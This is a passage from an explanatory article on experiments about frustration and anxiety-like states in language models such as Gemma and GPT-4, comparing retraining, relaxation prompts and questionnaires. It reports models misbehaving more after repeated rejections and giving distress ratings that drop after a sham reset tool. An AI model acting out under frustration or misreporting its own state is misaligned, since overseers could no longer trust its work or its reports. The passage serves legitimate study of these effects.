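They then tried to reduce the frustration through training. In one version, Gemma learned from 6,000 of its own correct solutions, narrated in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing an error. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points on a 10-point scale. Neutral narration with the same examples had a similar effect (1.20 points), so the calm tone apparently wasn't the reason.

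Another version learned a joyful character, and another learned from documents about an invented research field that treated failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers had them all continue the same conversations. The table shows changes from the original Gemma in percentage points. The third column gives the change after rejections minus the change after neutral replies.

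| Training | Misbehavior after seven rejections | Change specific to rejection | Repair of wrong arithmetic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration, with error-fixing | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration, with error-fixing | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm narration only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

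All five versions misbehaved less. But the three trained on narrated solutions improved about as much after neutral replies as after rejections, so they had mostly become better behaved in general, which relief from the effects of rejection can't explain.

The joyful character and the documents about failure reduced the extra misbehavior that followed rejection, as the CBT account predicts, but both made Gemma worse at correcting errors. The version trained on the documents fixed far fewer wrong steps than the original did, and it flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, compared with 10% for the original. These results come from one model, and the researchers trained the joyful and document versions only once each.

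Behavior and emotional language can also change together when training targets only behavior. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models to choose unhealthy responses to everyday situations, such as turning down a party invitation for fear of bringing everyone down. The models had to output only the number of their choice, but after training they completed sentences such as "I feel..." more negatively. A change in emotional language can therefore result from a change in behavior rather than cause it.

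### Relaxation exercises and questionnaires

Gemma's frustrated wording disappeared almost completely when the user changed the subject to a refrigerator, but its answers to a mood questionnaire were still more negative than in the control conversations. If the wording is the better guide to Gemma's state, research that relies on questionnaires alone could misjudge it.

One example is the GPT-4 experiment that Schulz and Scheuber examined, from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 answered a questionnaire that scores people's current anxiety from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 at first and 67.8 after it read first-person accounts of trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush. When a mindfulness exercise followed the account, the average was 44.4. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written for chatbots,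 brought the average down to 35.6. Neutral texts had much less effect.

Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the anxiety as metaphorical. Earlier research had found that anxiety-inducing prompts worsened biases, so the team hoped relaxation would reduce them, but they measured only questionnaire scores. The University of Zurich, where some of them work, said it "remains to be seen" how emotional stability affects performance.

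A model can report less distress because it has read that its distress should fall. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a task in which a program rejected every submission. The models rated their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool that was described as resetting their "processing state" to baseline but did nothing. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool had a smaller effect or none. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool returned a more neutral message.

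This looks like a placebo effect. Either the ratings were inaccurate, or the description changed an internal state that the ratings reflected, and Szeider allows for both. An experiment on relaxation prompts would need a similar sham exercise for comparison and a test of behavior.

Questionnaires designed for people may also measure something different in models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites research in which an anxiety questionnaire gave acceptably consistent results in only six of 12 models. Even consistent answers may not predict behavior. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers to values and personality questionnaires with how likely the models were to give various replies to everyday requests. Two values questionnaires' rankings of a model's values had an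 average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only about 0.3 with its everyday replies.

Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When they reworded the items to be less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. They didn't test anxiety questionnaires, but items such as "I am tense" also make it obvious what they measure. Researchers still give models scales for anxiety and depression, as in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026).

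### Reappraisal, suppression or retraining

Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a stressful event. According to *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), this can turn anxiety or anger into a more neutral or positive feeling. Suppression means hiding a feeling while still having it. CBT aims for reappraisal, as when the student replaces "I always fail" with "I usually pass."

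Soligo and colleagues reassured Gemma partly through reappraisal. They told the model that it could succeed by proving a puzzle impossible, which gave it a new way to interpret its failures and was more accurate than claiming that a solution existed. They also told it that it was naturally calm, but this didn't offer a new view of the puzzle. Mindfulness exercises work differently from reappraisal too, since they don't involve reconsidering the traumatic event.

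The training on 280 pairs is best described as simple retraining, because Gemma learned to avoid distressed responses without learning how to recover from them. The pairs rewarded a calmer answer whether or not it showed a better understanding of the puzzle, and after training Gemma often couldn't calm down once a distressed passage had begun. The internal measurements are evidence, however, that the training did more than suppress the expression of distress.

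The documents about failure come closest to reappraisal, because they taught Gemma a different view of what failure means. They produced the largest drops in misbehavior and in the internal measure of frustration. But they also damaged error correction, which suggests that developers need to check what else a model learns from them. A person told that failure is normal can conclude that it's worth trying again, or that mistakes don't matter.

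Jhaveri and colleagues oppose using training to eliminate these states. Frustration can be a useful signal that an approach isn't working, and training against it might hide the signal without removing the tendency to misbehave. They would rather keep a model's states within a range where it behaves well.

Sometimes the better remedy is to change the task, as a CBT therapist turns to problem-solving when a client's negative thought is true. Gemma's puzzle, for example, was impossible, and the prompt could have said so. Anthropic did something similar when it used signs of negative emotion during Mythos Preview's training to find and fix badly framed tasks.
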